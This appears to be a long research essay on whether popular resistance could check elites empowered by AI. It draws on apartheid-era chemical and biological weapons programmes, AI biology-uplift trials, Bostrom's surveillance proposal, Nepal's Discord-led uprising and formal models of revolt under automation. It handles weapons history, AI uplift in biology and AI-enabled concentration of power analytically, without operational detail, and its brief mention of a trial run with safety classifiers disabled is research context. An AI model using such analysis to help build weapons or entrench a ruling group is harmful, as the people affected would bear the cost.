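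South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret programme called Project Coast. According to Gould's *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981–1995* (2005), the military started it in 1981 and ended it in 1993. It was meant to produce irritants and incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for troops in Angola.

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated human rights abuses under apartheid, held hearings on the programme in 1998. The Commission concluded in its *Special Investigation into Project Coast* that a front company had supplied poisons for murdering individuals. The company's head researcher on military projects confirmed in an affidavit that he had written a list of poisoned items, and the military's surgeon general conceded that such a list had no place in a legitimate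 defensive programme. The Commission also found that the surgeon general had approved money for projects aimed at undermining "the health, if not the elimination, of entire communities".

The programme cost tens or even hundreds of millions of rand, but the Commission called its results "paltry". Some of those involved made themselves rich. The military planned to use street drugs for crowd control and had large quantities made, but the Commission found no scientific basis for the idea.

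Nobody at the hearings accepted direct responsibility, and the Commission could not determine exactly who was responsible. It questioned the project officer, Wouter Basson, for almost twelve hours on the last day its mandate allowed, but legal arguments took up much of the time. In 2002 a South African court acquitted him of all the criminal charges he faced. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, drew on evidence from that trial and treated the programme as a warning about weapons work without adequate supervision. The Commission also could not establish whether Mozambican soldiers who fell ill or died near the border in January 1992 had been victims of a chemical attack. Most of the scientific teams that investigated had reached no firm conclusion.

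Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had a similar programme. Carus (2018), in a *Book Review* of Glenn Cross's history *Dirty War*, recounts how the white minority refused in 1965 to transfer power to the black majority. A guerrilla war followed, and in the 1970s the security forces began using poisons. This was only a rumour until 1987, when the posthumous memoir of Ken Flower, Rhodesia's former intelligence chief, gave the rumour support. White rule ended in 1980. Small Wars Journal (2025) concludes that the programme caused thousands of guerrilla casualties and brought some early tactical advantages, but did not decide the war.

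Researchers still dispute whether Rhodesia deliberately caused an anthrax outbreak between 1978 and 1980. ZComm's *Why did Lawrence Livermore National Lab produce a 2015 study* says the outbreak killed at least 182 people and affected 10,000. It disputes the American laboratory's study, which suggests the outbreak was not an attack. The article can't settle the matter, because its writer first called the outbreak an attack in 1992 and is defending that claim.

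South Africa's role is also uncertain. Cross argues that it supplied Rhodesia with pathogens, expertise and money, but the CIA's review of *Dirty War* notes that he acknowledges having only "limited and fragmentary information" about the link. New Frame, a South African publication, argues that Rhodesian scientists shaped South Africa's later programme.

International law didn't prevent either programme. In 1963, South Africa had joined the 1925 protocol against chemical and biological warfare, according to a chronology from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* notes that the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution now prohibit the use of such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors and relies on other states to enforce it, so it would do little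 to restrain an elite that controlled most of the world's powerful states.

In both countries, the best-established uses were poisonings of individual opponents or guerrillas. Poison doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so a government can aim it at particular people. That fits the argument that contagious weapons are a poor tool for rulers. But these governments also needed the majority's labour, so we can infer little from their restraint about how an elite without that need would act.

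Project Coast also shows that secrecy can leave rulers dependent on a few experts. The Commission found that the military command relied on Basson and approved spending on work it did not understand. A ruler who chose biological weapons because he distrusted his soldiers would have to trust his scientists. If AI systems replaced the scientists, he would have to trust whoever controlled those systems.

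### Would such weapons help a resistance?

A resistance movement that used disease would harm the people it claimed to defend, and might kill thousands of them before the disease reached any of the elite. The elite would probably have better doctors and less contact with strangers, while its subjects lived in crowded cities and relied on public hospitals.

The movement would also lose the advantages that unarmed campaigns have had. Few people would march beside a group that had started an epidemic, and soldiers would have good reason to obey orders against it. Foreign governments would be more likely to help hunt the group than to shelter it. A single fanatic who claimed to act for the movement could do much of the same damage to its support, and a false accusation might do some of it.

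The threat of disease is no better as a bargaining tool. A movement that threatened an epidemic would be threatening its own side, and an elite that cared little about its subjects would have little reason to give in.

### What AI has added so far

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares the danger from many weak actors with that from a few powerful ones. In its model, an attacker must complete a chain of separate steps. The paper finds that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that this can quickly reverse as the number of steps falls.

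Suppose, as an invented example, that one government succeeds at each step 90% of the time, while each of 1,000 small groups succeeds 10% of the time. With five steps, the government has a 59% chance of completing them all, and the small groups can expect 0.01 successes in total. With only two steps, the government's chance is 81%, but the groups can expect ten successes. So it matters whether AI makes weak actors capable or mainly helps those who are already strong.

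The best direct evidence on weak actors comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to complete tasks requiring skills that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

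Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

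Tests outside the laboratory had suggested a larger effect. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a trial that Anthropic published in May 2025, in which its Claude Opus 4 model improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53. That trial tested planning, while Hong and colleagues tested what people could do in a laboratory, and they warn that AI's strong performance on benchmarks may not carry over to practical work.

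Their results apply to novices using models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. In June 2026, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a developer's judgements about its own product, but if they are right, AI currently gives more help to organisations that already have money and experts, as an elite would. An elite could also use models without the safeguards that restrict everyone else.

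### Fear as an argument for watching everyone

Biological weapons could weaken resistance even if nobody used them, because fear of them gives governments a reason to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if an invention made mass destruction easy for individuals. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion. To prevent attacks, states would have to notice these people's preparations and stop them in time.

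Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious activity. He calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's GDP. He also thought that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

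Such a system would also record every conversation in which people planned a strike or a march. Surveillance already deters protest by making participants easier to find. Bostrom acknowledged that better tools of social control "could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion". He left open whether the hypothesis was true and did not claim that the benefits of surveillance outweighed its dangers.

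*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* accepts that bioterrorism has been rare, but attributes this mostly to technical limits and expects that many people would be willing to attack if the means became widely available. The historical record can't easily settle this disagreement, because attacks would be rare whether few people were willing or many were willing but unable.

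Another objection is that a government's surveillance of its citizens does little to restrain the government itself. Project Coast was a military programme, run by the people with the most power to watch others. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's warning that the focus on lone attackers leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Bostrom's imagined system also monitors its own officers, but an elite that controlled the system could switch that monitoring off.

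Governments can also reduce the danger without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies provide sensitive services. These measures would give only partial protection, but they would affect thousands of specialists instead of billions of people. Outside inspectors would have to check government laboratories too, or the rules would not cover the state's own programmes.

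Defences that protect everyone would help against both elites and lone attackers. An elite's threat to use biological weapons depends on the elite being better protected than the public, so cleaner air in schools and workplaces, early warning of outbreaks and vaccines for all would weaken the threat. None of these measures requires the police to monitor who attends meetings. But a government could withhold vaccines or conceal an outbreak, so people would be safer if several countries could make the vaccines and independent laboratories could warn the public.

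Paying for such defences is itself a collective action problem, so governments usually have to provide the money, and they can take it away. The US government's proposed 2026 budget would have halved spending on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and cut about 36% from the agency that funds the development of emergency vaccines and treatments.

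## Can people use AI to coordinate?

In September 2025, young Nepalis organised a protest, saw their government fall and proposed a new prime minister, largely through a chat app designed for video gamers. AI gave them little help, but their hurried attempt to coordinate strangers online shows what this takes and where AI might make it easier.

### How a chat room helped choose a prime minister

On 4 September, the government of Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the authorities. Many young people were already angry about corruption and saw the ban as an attempt to silence them. Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State* describes how activists opened a server, a group of chat rooms, on Discord the night before a protest planned for 8 September. Discord was one of the blocked platforms, but people could reach it through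 services that hide a user's location. Two hours after opening, the server had 217 people online. Volunteers planned duties for medics and clean-up crews. They also designed banners with a code that linked to the server, so that press photographs of the march would spread the link.

Security forces killed 19 protesters the next day. On 9 September crowds burned parliament and the Supreme Court, and Oli resigned. *This time I voted for the new*, an article by the UN Development Programme, puts the total death toll at 77 or more.

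The army then took charge of security. According to Open's *Dissent is Digital*, the army chief, General Ashok Raj Sigdel, invited protest groups to suggest an interim prime minister, and about 20 groups came to army headquarters. On 10 September, members of the Discord server debated for hours and voted on a shortlist of five. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for taking on corruption.

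Only about 5% of the Discord server's members voted, so membership figures make the vote look bigger than it was. *The digital revolution brought by 'Discord'* (Baral, 2025) put membership at 162,000, and *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026) put it at 154,300. Al Jazeera's *'More egalitarian'* reports that more than 10,000 people joined the debate, many of them Nepalis living abroad, and that about 6,000 more watched on YouTube. Gyawali counts 7,586 votes and Green European Journal counts 7,713. Either total equals about 0.04% of Nepal's nearly 19 million registered voters. Green European Journal reports that Karki received 3,833 votes, which would be 49.7% of its own total but 50.5% of Gyawali's, so it is unclear whether she won a majority.

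Nobody can establish who cast those votes. Members used pseudonyms, the organisers could not check identities, and one person could have voted from several accounts. The Nation (2025) asked who had drawn up the shortlist, selected the moderators and stopped people from voting twice. DCode reports that organisers from Hami Nepal, the charity that ran the server, drafted shortlists, but it does not explain how they chose the names. Many members wanted Kathmandu's mayor, the rapper Balendra Shah, but the moderators said they couldn't reach him.

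The poll also had no legal force. Mulmi (2025) explains in *From Streets to Discord* that the constitution did not allow a former chief justice who was not a member of parliament to become prime minister. President Ram Chandra Poudel appointed Karki on 12 September under the "doctrine of necessity", the idea that an emergency can justify an otherwise unlawful step. Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* says that the president and military leaders accepted the poll's result, but The Daily Star's *Gen Z chose Nepal’s new PM in Discord ahead of official announcement* calls it unclear whether the vote directly affected the appointment. The poll gave the protesters a name to propose, but it mattered only because the army was willing to ask them for one, and a ruler with an obedient machine army might not have asked.

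About 11 million people voted in Nepal's election on 5 March 2026. Shah's party, the four-year-old Rastriya Swatantra Party, won 182 of the 275 seats, according to official results reported by Newsday. The result was much stronger evidence than the Discord poll that the public wanted new leaders. Shah became prime minister on 27 March, and his government took Oli into custody the next morning (Rana, 2026, *A generational change in Nepali politics*). Critics objected to the arrest, which lacked proper paperwork, and to the demolition of riverside settlements (Hindustan Times, *Nepal's 'Super PM' Balen Shah marks one month in office*). A year after the uprising, injured protesters and bereaved families told The Kathmandu Post that the government had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised them (*Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics*, 2026).

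### What a movement needs

Nepal's organisers had to agree on demands, choose spokespeople, keep out anyone trying to wreck the movement and find out how many people would act. They improvised a way to do each, but better tools exist or are in development.

| Need | What Nepalis used | Tool that might help |
|---|---|---|
| A count of the willing | Guesses based on how many were online | Conditional pledges |
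| A shared demand | Chat and voice calls | Group statements written by AI |
| Trusted representatives | An anonymous poll | Ballots that voters can check |
| Protection from infiltration | Volunteer moderators | Proof that each account belongs to a different person |

The guesses about turnout were poor. The night before the march, one member saw 217 people online and predicted that about 2,000 would come. Gyawali puts the actual crowd at 30,000.

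With checkable ballots, software encrypts each vote and publishes it so that the voter can confirm it was included. Anyone can then verify the total without learning how anybody voted. If the Discord server had used such a system, anyone who suspected the moderators of miscounting could have checked the total. But this verifies only the count, so the vote still needs a reliable way to decide who may take part.

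### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if a certain number of other people make the same promise. The fundraising site Kickstarter works this way, charging a project's backers only if their pledges reach the target.

In the regime-change game, a regime of strength 0.5 survived at a participation cost *t* of 0.8 because people doubted that enough others would act. Suppose people can sign a pledge that takes effect only if at least half the population signs. If too few sign, nobody acts and signers get 0, the same as those who refused. If enough sign, the regime falls and each signer gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Signing may leave people better off and can't leave them worse off, so everyone has reason to sign.

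Free riding makes this harder if people who stay at home still receive all but a share *s* of the gain. If enough others have already signed, signing is worth 1 − *t* and refusing is worth 1 − *s*, so signing is better only if *s* is greater than *t*. In the earlier example, with *t* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.5, the regime of strength 0.5 survived without a pledge. With a pledge, signing is worth 0.7 and refusing 0.5, so people sign and the regime falls. But if *t* rose to 0.6, people would do better to let others sign, unless they thought their own signature might be needed to reach the target. So a pledge can remove the fear of acting alone, but a movement still has to reward or honour those who take part.

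People could also set different conditions. If all 100 people in Granovetter's stalled crowd had typed their thresholds into a program, it would have found that they could act together, because each would be joined by 99 others. That program would only have to sort a list of numbers, whereas AI would be more useful for collecting complicated conditions. For example, a nurse might agree to strike if her union does and somebody covers the emergency ward. A language model could ask thousands of nurses about such conditions in their own languages.

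Pledges are hard to enforce. The Free State Project asked Americans to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but several years later most of the signers had not moved. Organisers can allow for broken pledges by raising the target. If a movement needs half the population and expects 70% of signers to keep their pledge, it needs about 71% of the population to sign.

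A government could also sabotage the pledge. If it takes effect at 10,000 signatures and the police add 6,000 fake ones, only 4,000 people will march, expecting a crowd of 10,000. The police would also want the list of names. Encryption could hide the names and reveal only the count, but few people under such a government could check whether the software really did this.

### Letting AI draft the demand

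People who agree that a government should go may disagree about what should replace it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose one statement. Members criticised it, and the AI revised it in response.

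The experiments had 5,734 British participants. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, who were other participants, 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and groups tended to be less divided after the process. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public had similar results.

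A preference of 56% is a modest advantage, but the AI can serve thousands of groups at once. But participants did not talk to each other directly, and the system did not check their facts. They also had no reason to fear arrest for what they wrote, and did not have to act on the statement afterwards.

Later field trials dealt with real disputes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with about 138 people during the war in Gaza. Participants answered questions and voted on each other's answers, and language models helped turn the most widely supported ideas into joint statements. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements, which included demands to world leaders. This shows that AI can help people on opposing sides of a war write a common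 demand. But the participants already worked for peace, and the trial had no comparison group working without AI.

In 2025, the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for its future. Nearly 8,000 took part through Polis, an online tool where people vote on each other's short statements. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that appeal across the groups. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit then helped summarise about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes. The Elcano Royal Institute suggests that such tools could correct some faults of ordinary social media, which tends to favour posts that provoke a reaction. But the local government had invited these views, whereas a resistance movement would have to run its own system while the authorities tried to block or infiltrate it.

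Whoever runs an AI mediator could also bias its statements, for example by leaving out a demand for elections. Members of a large movement might not notice, because none of them could read every contribution. They could vote on competing statements drafted by models from several developers, which would make a hidden bias easier to spot unless the models shared it.

### Proving that each account is a person

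Pledges and votes are unreliable if one operator can run 10,000 accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows an account belongs to a real person without revealing who she is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that she is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. Her phone can prove to a website that she has a credential, using a cryptographic method that hides which one. The phone creates a different pseudonym for each site, so a site can reject a second account from the same person, but two sites can't link her accounts.

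World, a network run by a company that Sam Altman co-founded, already offers something similar. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they have not signed up before. Kenya suspended its sign-ups in 2023 and Spain ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024, over privacy concerns. Altman also heads OpenAI, so the leader of a major AI developer helped create one of the best-known ways of telling people from machines.

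An issuer can become a point of control even if it never learns what people write. It could refuse or cancel dissidents' credentials, which would shut them out of every site that required one. It could also create credentials for people who don't exist. In Nepal's poll, 4,000 invented voters backing a single rival would have beaten Karki's 3,833 votes. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. But someone could then get a credential from each, so with five issuers, one person might have five votes.

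Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They warn that requiring real names would endanger dissidents, and favour letting people post anonymously once they have proved that they are human. Even perfect proof that every member is human would not keep out informers or police officers. Movements have usually dealt with informers by relying on people who know each other and telling each group only what it needs to know. This is safer but slower, and it can't be done on a server that anyone can join.

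Credentials also don't stop people from posting things that are false. During Nepal's uprising, AI-generated clips of well-known news presenters spread false claims, according to Nieman Reports' *Nepal's Discord Revolution and the Press*. Members of the Discord server set up a fact-checking room, where they showed, for example, that a photograph of a protest leader with the ousted foreign minister was misleadingly dated.

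### Would the elite have better tools?

About half of Nepal's population had no internet access, so the people who gathered on Discord were younger and better connected than the country they hoped to represent. AI could help some people take part by reading messages aloud or translating them, but only if they can get online.

Access to the models themselves is more equal than one might expect. Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, though its comparison can't include models that companies keep for themselves. Once people have copied an open model onto their own machines, its developer can't switch it off or read what they ask it. But open models will remain competitive only while somebody pays to train them and is willing to give them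 away.

Computing power is highly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its dataset, up from 40% in 2019, and that the United States hosted about three quarters of it. If an elite has the same model as its opponents but 1,000 times as many chips, it can run about 1,000 times as many AI agents. This matters a great deal for flooding a network with messages or searching everyone's posts, but less for translating a leaflet or drafting a demand, because a movement gains little from having more computing power than those tasks need.

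Movements also depend on services that other people own. Green European Journal reports that TikTok, which had complied with Nepal's registration rules, cut live feeds and removed protest videos while police were shooting. Discord could have closed the server at any time. Some Nepalis prepared for an internet shutdown by downloading Bitchat, an app that passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. They downloaded it more than 48,000 times on 8 September. Such apps work without the internet, but their messages reach only people connected by a chain of nearby phones.

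Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why a movement would be at a disadvantage if it fought the elite's AI agents with its own. Platforms tend to reward posts that stir up outrage, fear and group loyalty, which manipulators are happy to produce. And agents meant to serve the public can't use deception or impersonation without undermining that purpose. Large numbers of agents, even if deployed with good intentions, could also drown out human voices and leave people even less able to tell what their neighbours think. Adding 100,000 fake opponents to the elite's 100,000 fake supporters wouldn't help anyone find the real people on either side. AI agents seem more useful to a movement when they openly help individuals, for instance by explaining a proposal to someone who has no time to read it.

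### Movements without leaders

Hami Nepal told the server's members that it was not there to lead and that the real leaders were Nepal's young people. Chenoweth and Cebul observe that many recent youth movements have rejected formal leadership in this way. Such movements can gather quickly and respond to what ordinary members want. They are also hard to suppress completely, because the police can't stop them by arresting one person. Even so, Hong Kong's authorities pursued many key organisers of the 2019 protests.

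The lack of leaders also makes it hard to impose discipline. When some of the marchers in Kathmandu pushed towards parliament, a moderator asked everyone on the server to fall back, but the crowd was already beyond the moderators' control. The moderators blamed infiltrators from political parties, which nobody has been able to confirm or rule out. After the shootings, thousands of people joined the server every hour. Some members shared the locations of politicians' property and called for revenge, while others pleaded for calm. The volunteer moderators could no longer keep up. An AI moderator could have read every message and removed threats within seconds, but somebody would have had to decide what counted as a threat, and the AI could have done nothing about people already in the street.

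Bargaining is harder still. Suppose a government offers to free political prisoners if 100,000 marchers go home. If one marcher in ten ignores the deal, 10,000 people remain on the street. A government that expects this has little reason to make the offer. AI could poll the marchers within minutes and tell their negotiators which terms most would accept, but it couldn't make the rest comply. Chenoweth and Cebul note that negotiated transitions to democracy are often the most durable, and that groups with clear representatives are more likely to shape them.

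Movements that say they have no leaders usually end up with some. Hami Nepal's founder, Sudan Gurung, became the protesters' chief negotiator, and representatives of the charity joined meetings to pick Karki's ministers, according to a Reuters report cited by Columbia Journalism Review. Factions of the movement objected to some of her choices before she had finished forming a cabinet. Gurung became home minister under Shah, resigned within a month during an investigation into his finances, and returned to the post in June 2026. The server's members had never elected him. A movement that says it has no leaders may therefore find it harder to hold the people who lead it to account.

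Nepal's young activists gained lasting power by working with a party that already had candidates and an organisation. Young people in Bangladesh had also brought down a government, but they formed their own party and won six of the 300 seats in parliament.

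## How long would a majority keep its bargaining power?

Nepal's young activists kept some of their influence after the protests ended because they had helped a party into power. Most crowds lose their influence once they go home, and rulers know this when they make promises to them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, even though the new voters were likely to tax them.

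### What the fear of revolt is worth

In their model, a rich elite sets taxes, and a poor majority can't vote but can revolt. A simplified version shows how much the elite has to give away. Total income is 1 a year, of which the majority earns 0.4 and the elite 0.6. A revolt destroys a share μ of the economy for good and leaves the rest to the majority. People revolt if that would make them better off, so the elite has to top up their earnings, *y*, until it wouldn't:

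concession = (1 − μ) − *y*,

or nothing if the result is negative.

If μ is 0.3, a revolt would leave the majority with 0.7, so the elite must hand over 0.3, half of its income. If μ is 0.7, a revolt would leave the majority with only 0.3, which is less than it already earns, so the elite concedes nothing.

Now suppose automation cuts the majority's earnings to 0.05. At μ = 0.7, a revolt would still leave them 0.3, so the elite must concede 0.25 to prevent one. Losing their wages has given people a credible threat they didn't have before. But they end up with 0.3 instead of 0.4, and most of it now comes from an elite that pays only while it fears a revolt, not because it needs their work.

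AI might also make the economy far larger. If total income rose to 10, the elite could restore the majority's old income of 0.4 by giving up only 3.5% of the total. In the model, however, it still has no reason to do this unless it is afraid.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt always succeeds. They also leave out the problem of coordination, and they rule out free riding by assuming that rebels can exclude everyone else from the proceeds. Their model therefore describes what a majority could demand if it had already solved the problems of acting together.

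### Why promises made in fear are not enough

Revolts are possible only now and then, for example when a war or a bad harvest has brought people together. Once the threat of revolt passes, the elite has no reason to keep making concessions, and people can foresee this.

Suppose a revolt is possible in a share *q* of years, at random, and the elite pays only in those years. People count each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. In a year when they could revolt, the present then carries a tenth of the total weight and the future carries nine tenths. A payment of *T* in each dangerous year is therefore worth the same as a steady yearly income of

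*T* × (0.1 + 0.9*q*).

With μ at 0.3 and earnings of 0.4, this has to reach 0.3. If a revolt is possible every other year, *T* must be about 0.55, which the elite can just afford out of its 0.6. If a revolt is possible one year in ten, *T* must be 1.58, more than the whole economy produces. In that case, no payment the elite can make this year would make up for the later years when no revolt is possible, but the vote can, because it lets the majority set taxes in those years too.

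Oddly, a well-organised majority may therefore get money instead of votes, because it can threaten the elite often. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its day, built a welfare state. Ova points out that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to their paper in 2018. Acemoglu's 2026 lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, present a less clear-cut result. When payments fall only slightly short, the elite sometimes extends the vote and sometimes risks withholding it, and revolutions can happen.

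In the lectures, the elite can also use force. An elite that would otherwise concede 0.3 will choose repression if that costs it less. It concedes if relying on soldiers and police would cost 0.4, but uses repression if machines lower the cost to 0.1. Greater inequality also makes repression more attractive, because a democracy would take more from the rich. Xu's study of China's Golden Shield fits this reasoning, since welfare spending grew more slowly where the police had better surveillance.

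In *Workers of the world, unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that a revolution abroad showed both monarchs and their opponents how dangerous the situation was. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. That would raise a 5% chance of reform to about 8.4%. Foreign revolutions may also have spread democratic ideas, so fear may not explain all of the increase. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform. This may be because governments at war need willing soldiers and workers, whom an elite with an automated army and automated factories wouldn't need.

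The original model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops this assumption. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a reason to stage a coup, and very unequal countries may alternate between democracy and elite rule. Elites can also keep the elections and buy back their influence. In one model from Acemoglu's lectures, they spend just enough extra under democracy to cancel the majority's advantage. Institutions can therefore preserve a majority's power after mass protests end, but only while dismantling or bypassing them remains difficult, and AI could make both easier.

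### Is the chance to revolt closing?

Strikes and mass protests become less effective as machines replace workers and soldiers, and some writers on AI conclude that a majority will soon have nothing left to threaten with. If the government then cancels elections, people who live on its payments cannot force it to hold elections or to keep paying them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on force. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that states and companies have less reason to invest in people if AI does the work. They expect companies to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first, then lay off increasingly senior staff. They also fear that whoever is rich at that point will stay rich, since nobody else could rise by working. But they argue that this isn't inevitable, and propose developing technology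 that keeps people economically useful and strengthening democratic institutions.

How automation affects the majority's bargaining power depends on what machines learn to do first. The figures below are invented. Suppose a successful revolt leaves the majority with 0.7 and a failed one leaves it with nothing.

| Stage | Majority's earnings | Chance a revolt succeeds | Expected income from revolt | Concession |
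|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.40 | 50% | 0.35 | none |
| Machines do office work | 0.20 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Machines start to police | 0.10 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Machines do nearly everything | 0.05 | 5% | 0.035 | none |

The majority can extract the most from the elite after people have lost their wages but before the elite can control them with machines. If the elite automated its army before it automated people's jobs, that period would never come. AI can already do a good deal of office work, while robots still do little police work, so jobs may well be automated first. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

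People might also fail to notice that they were losing power while they could still resist. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Forethought's Rose Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties pick the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in. Hadshar thinks that people would find it hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power, and that wars or mass unemployment might distract them.

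She is worried about future systems. In the December 2025 interview, she said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level forever.

### What happens when rulers live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing example of rulers growing rich without most people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Under certain conditions, oil is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

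Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the main challenge in 2011, arguing that comparing countries can mislead because oil states differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with more authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests was associated with less. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil's harm to democracy appears only from about the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the revenue.

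Other studies that follow countries over time also disagree. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* concluded that even large swings in revenue matter little in a country with an established oil industry, and found little reason to fear that oil would push Russia deep into autocracy. Russia has since become much more autocratic, though this doesn't show that oil was the cause.

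Countries have tended to become more democratic as their oil ran down, which supports Ross. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries past their peak in production and found that 33 were more democratic ten years later. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers. If this is right, rulers make concessions when they need their people again. But income from AI might keep growing instead of running out as oil does.

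Oil states also show that people can do well without being economically necessary. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In Qatar, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population and receive generous benefits, while the foreign workers who do most of the work have few rights. The economy depends on those workers far more than on most citizens, so usefulness alone doesn't give people political power. Norway and Alaska suggest that a public can keep its share of a windfall if it already controls the government when the money arrives, though neither public had to defend that control against an army of machines.

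### Would people resist early?

People may resist before they lose their leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating the public as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, and people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If the public blames AI for layoffs, for example, it may turn against AI companies even if the real cause was a bad business decision.

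Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. The government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing Riots also failed to stop the machines, but they may have helped the cause of parliamentary reform. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that voters who had seen rioting nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Parliament widened the franchise the next year, although most farm labourers still couldn't vote.

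Some workers have already won limits on AI. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days and won an agreement that studios can't credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. Dockers on the American east coast struck for three days in October 2024 and then won a large pay rise and a contract that restricts automation. These strikes worked because employers still needed the strikers. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the workers whom earlier machines displaced.

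In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% said they were more excited. This concern could lead many people to support limits on AI, but worrying about a technology is far from being ready to strike over it. Protests aimed at AI companies have been small. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to spoil training data, and accepts that current protests are not large enough to halt the spread of AI. He also expects some opposition to these efforts from people whose jobs depend on AI companies.

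### Would people get used to having less?

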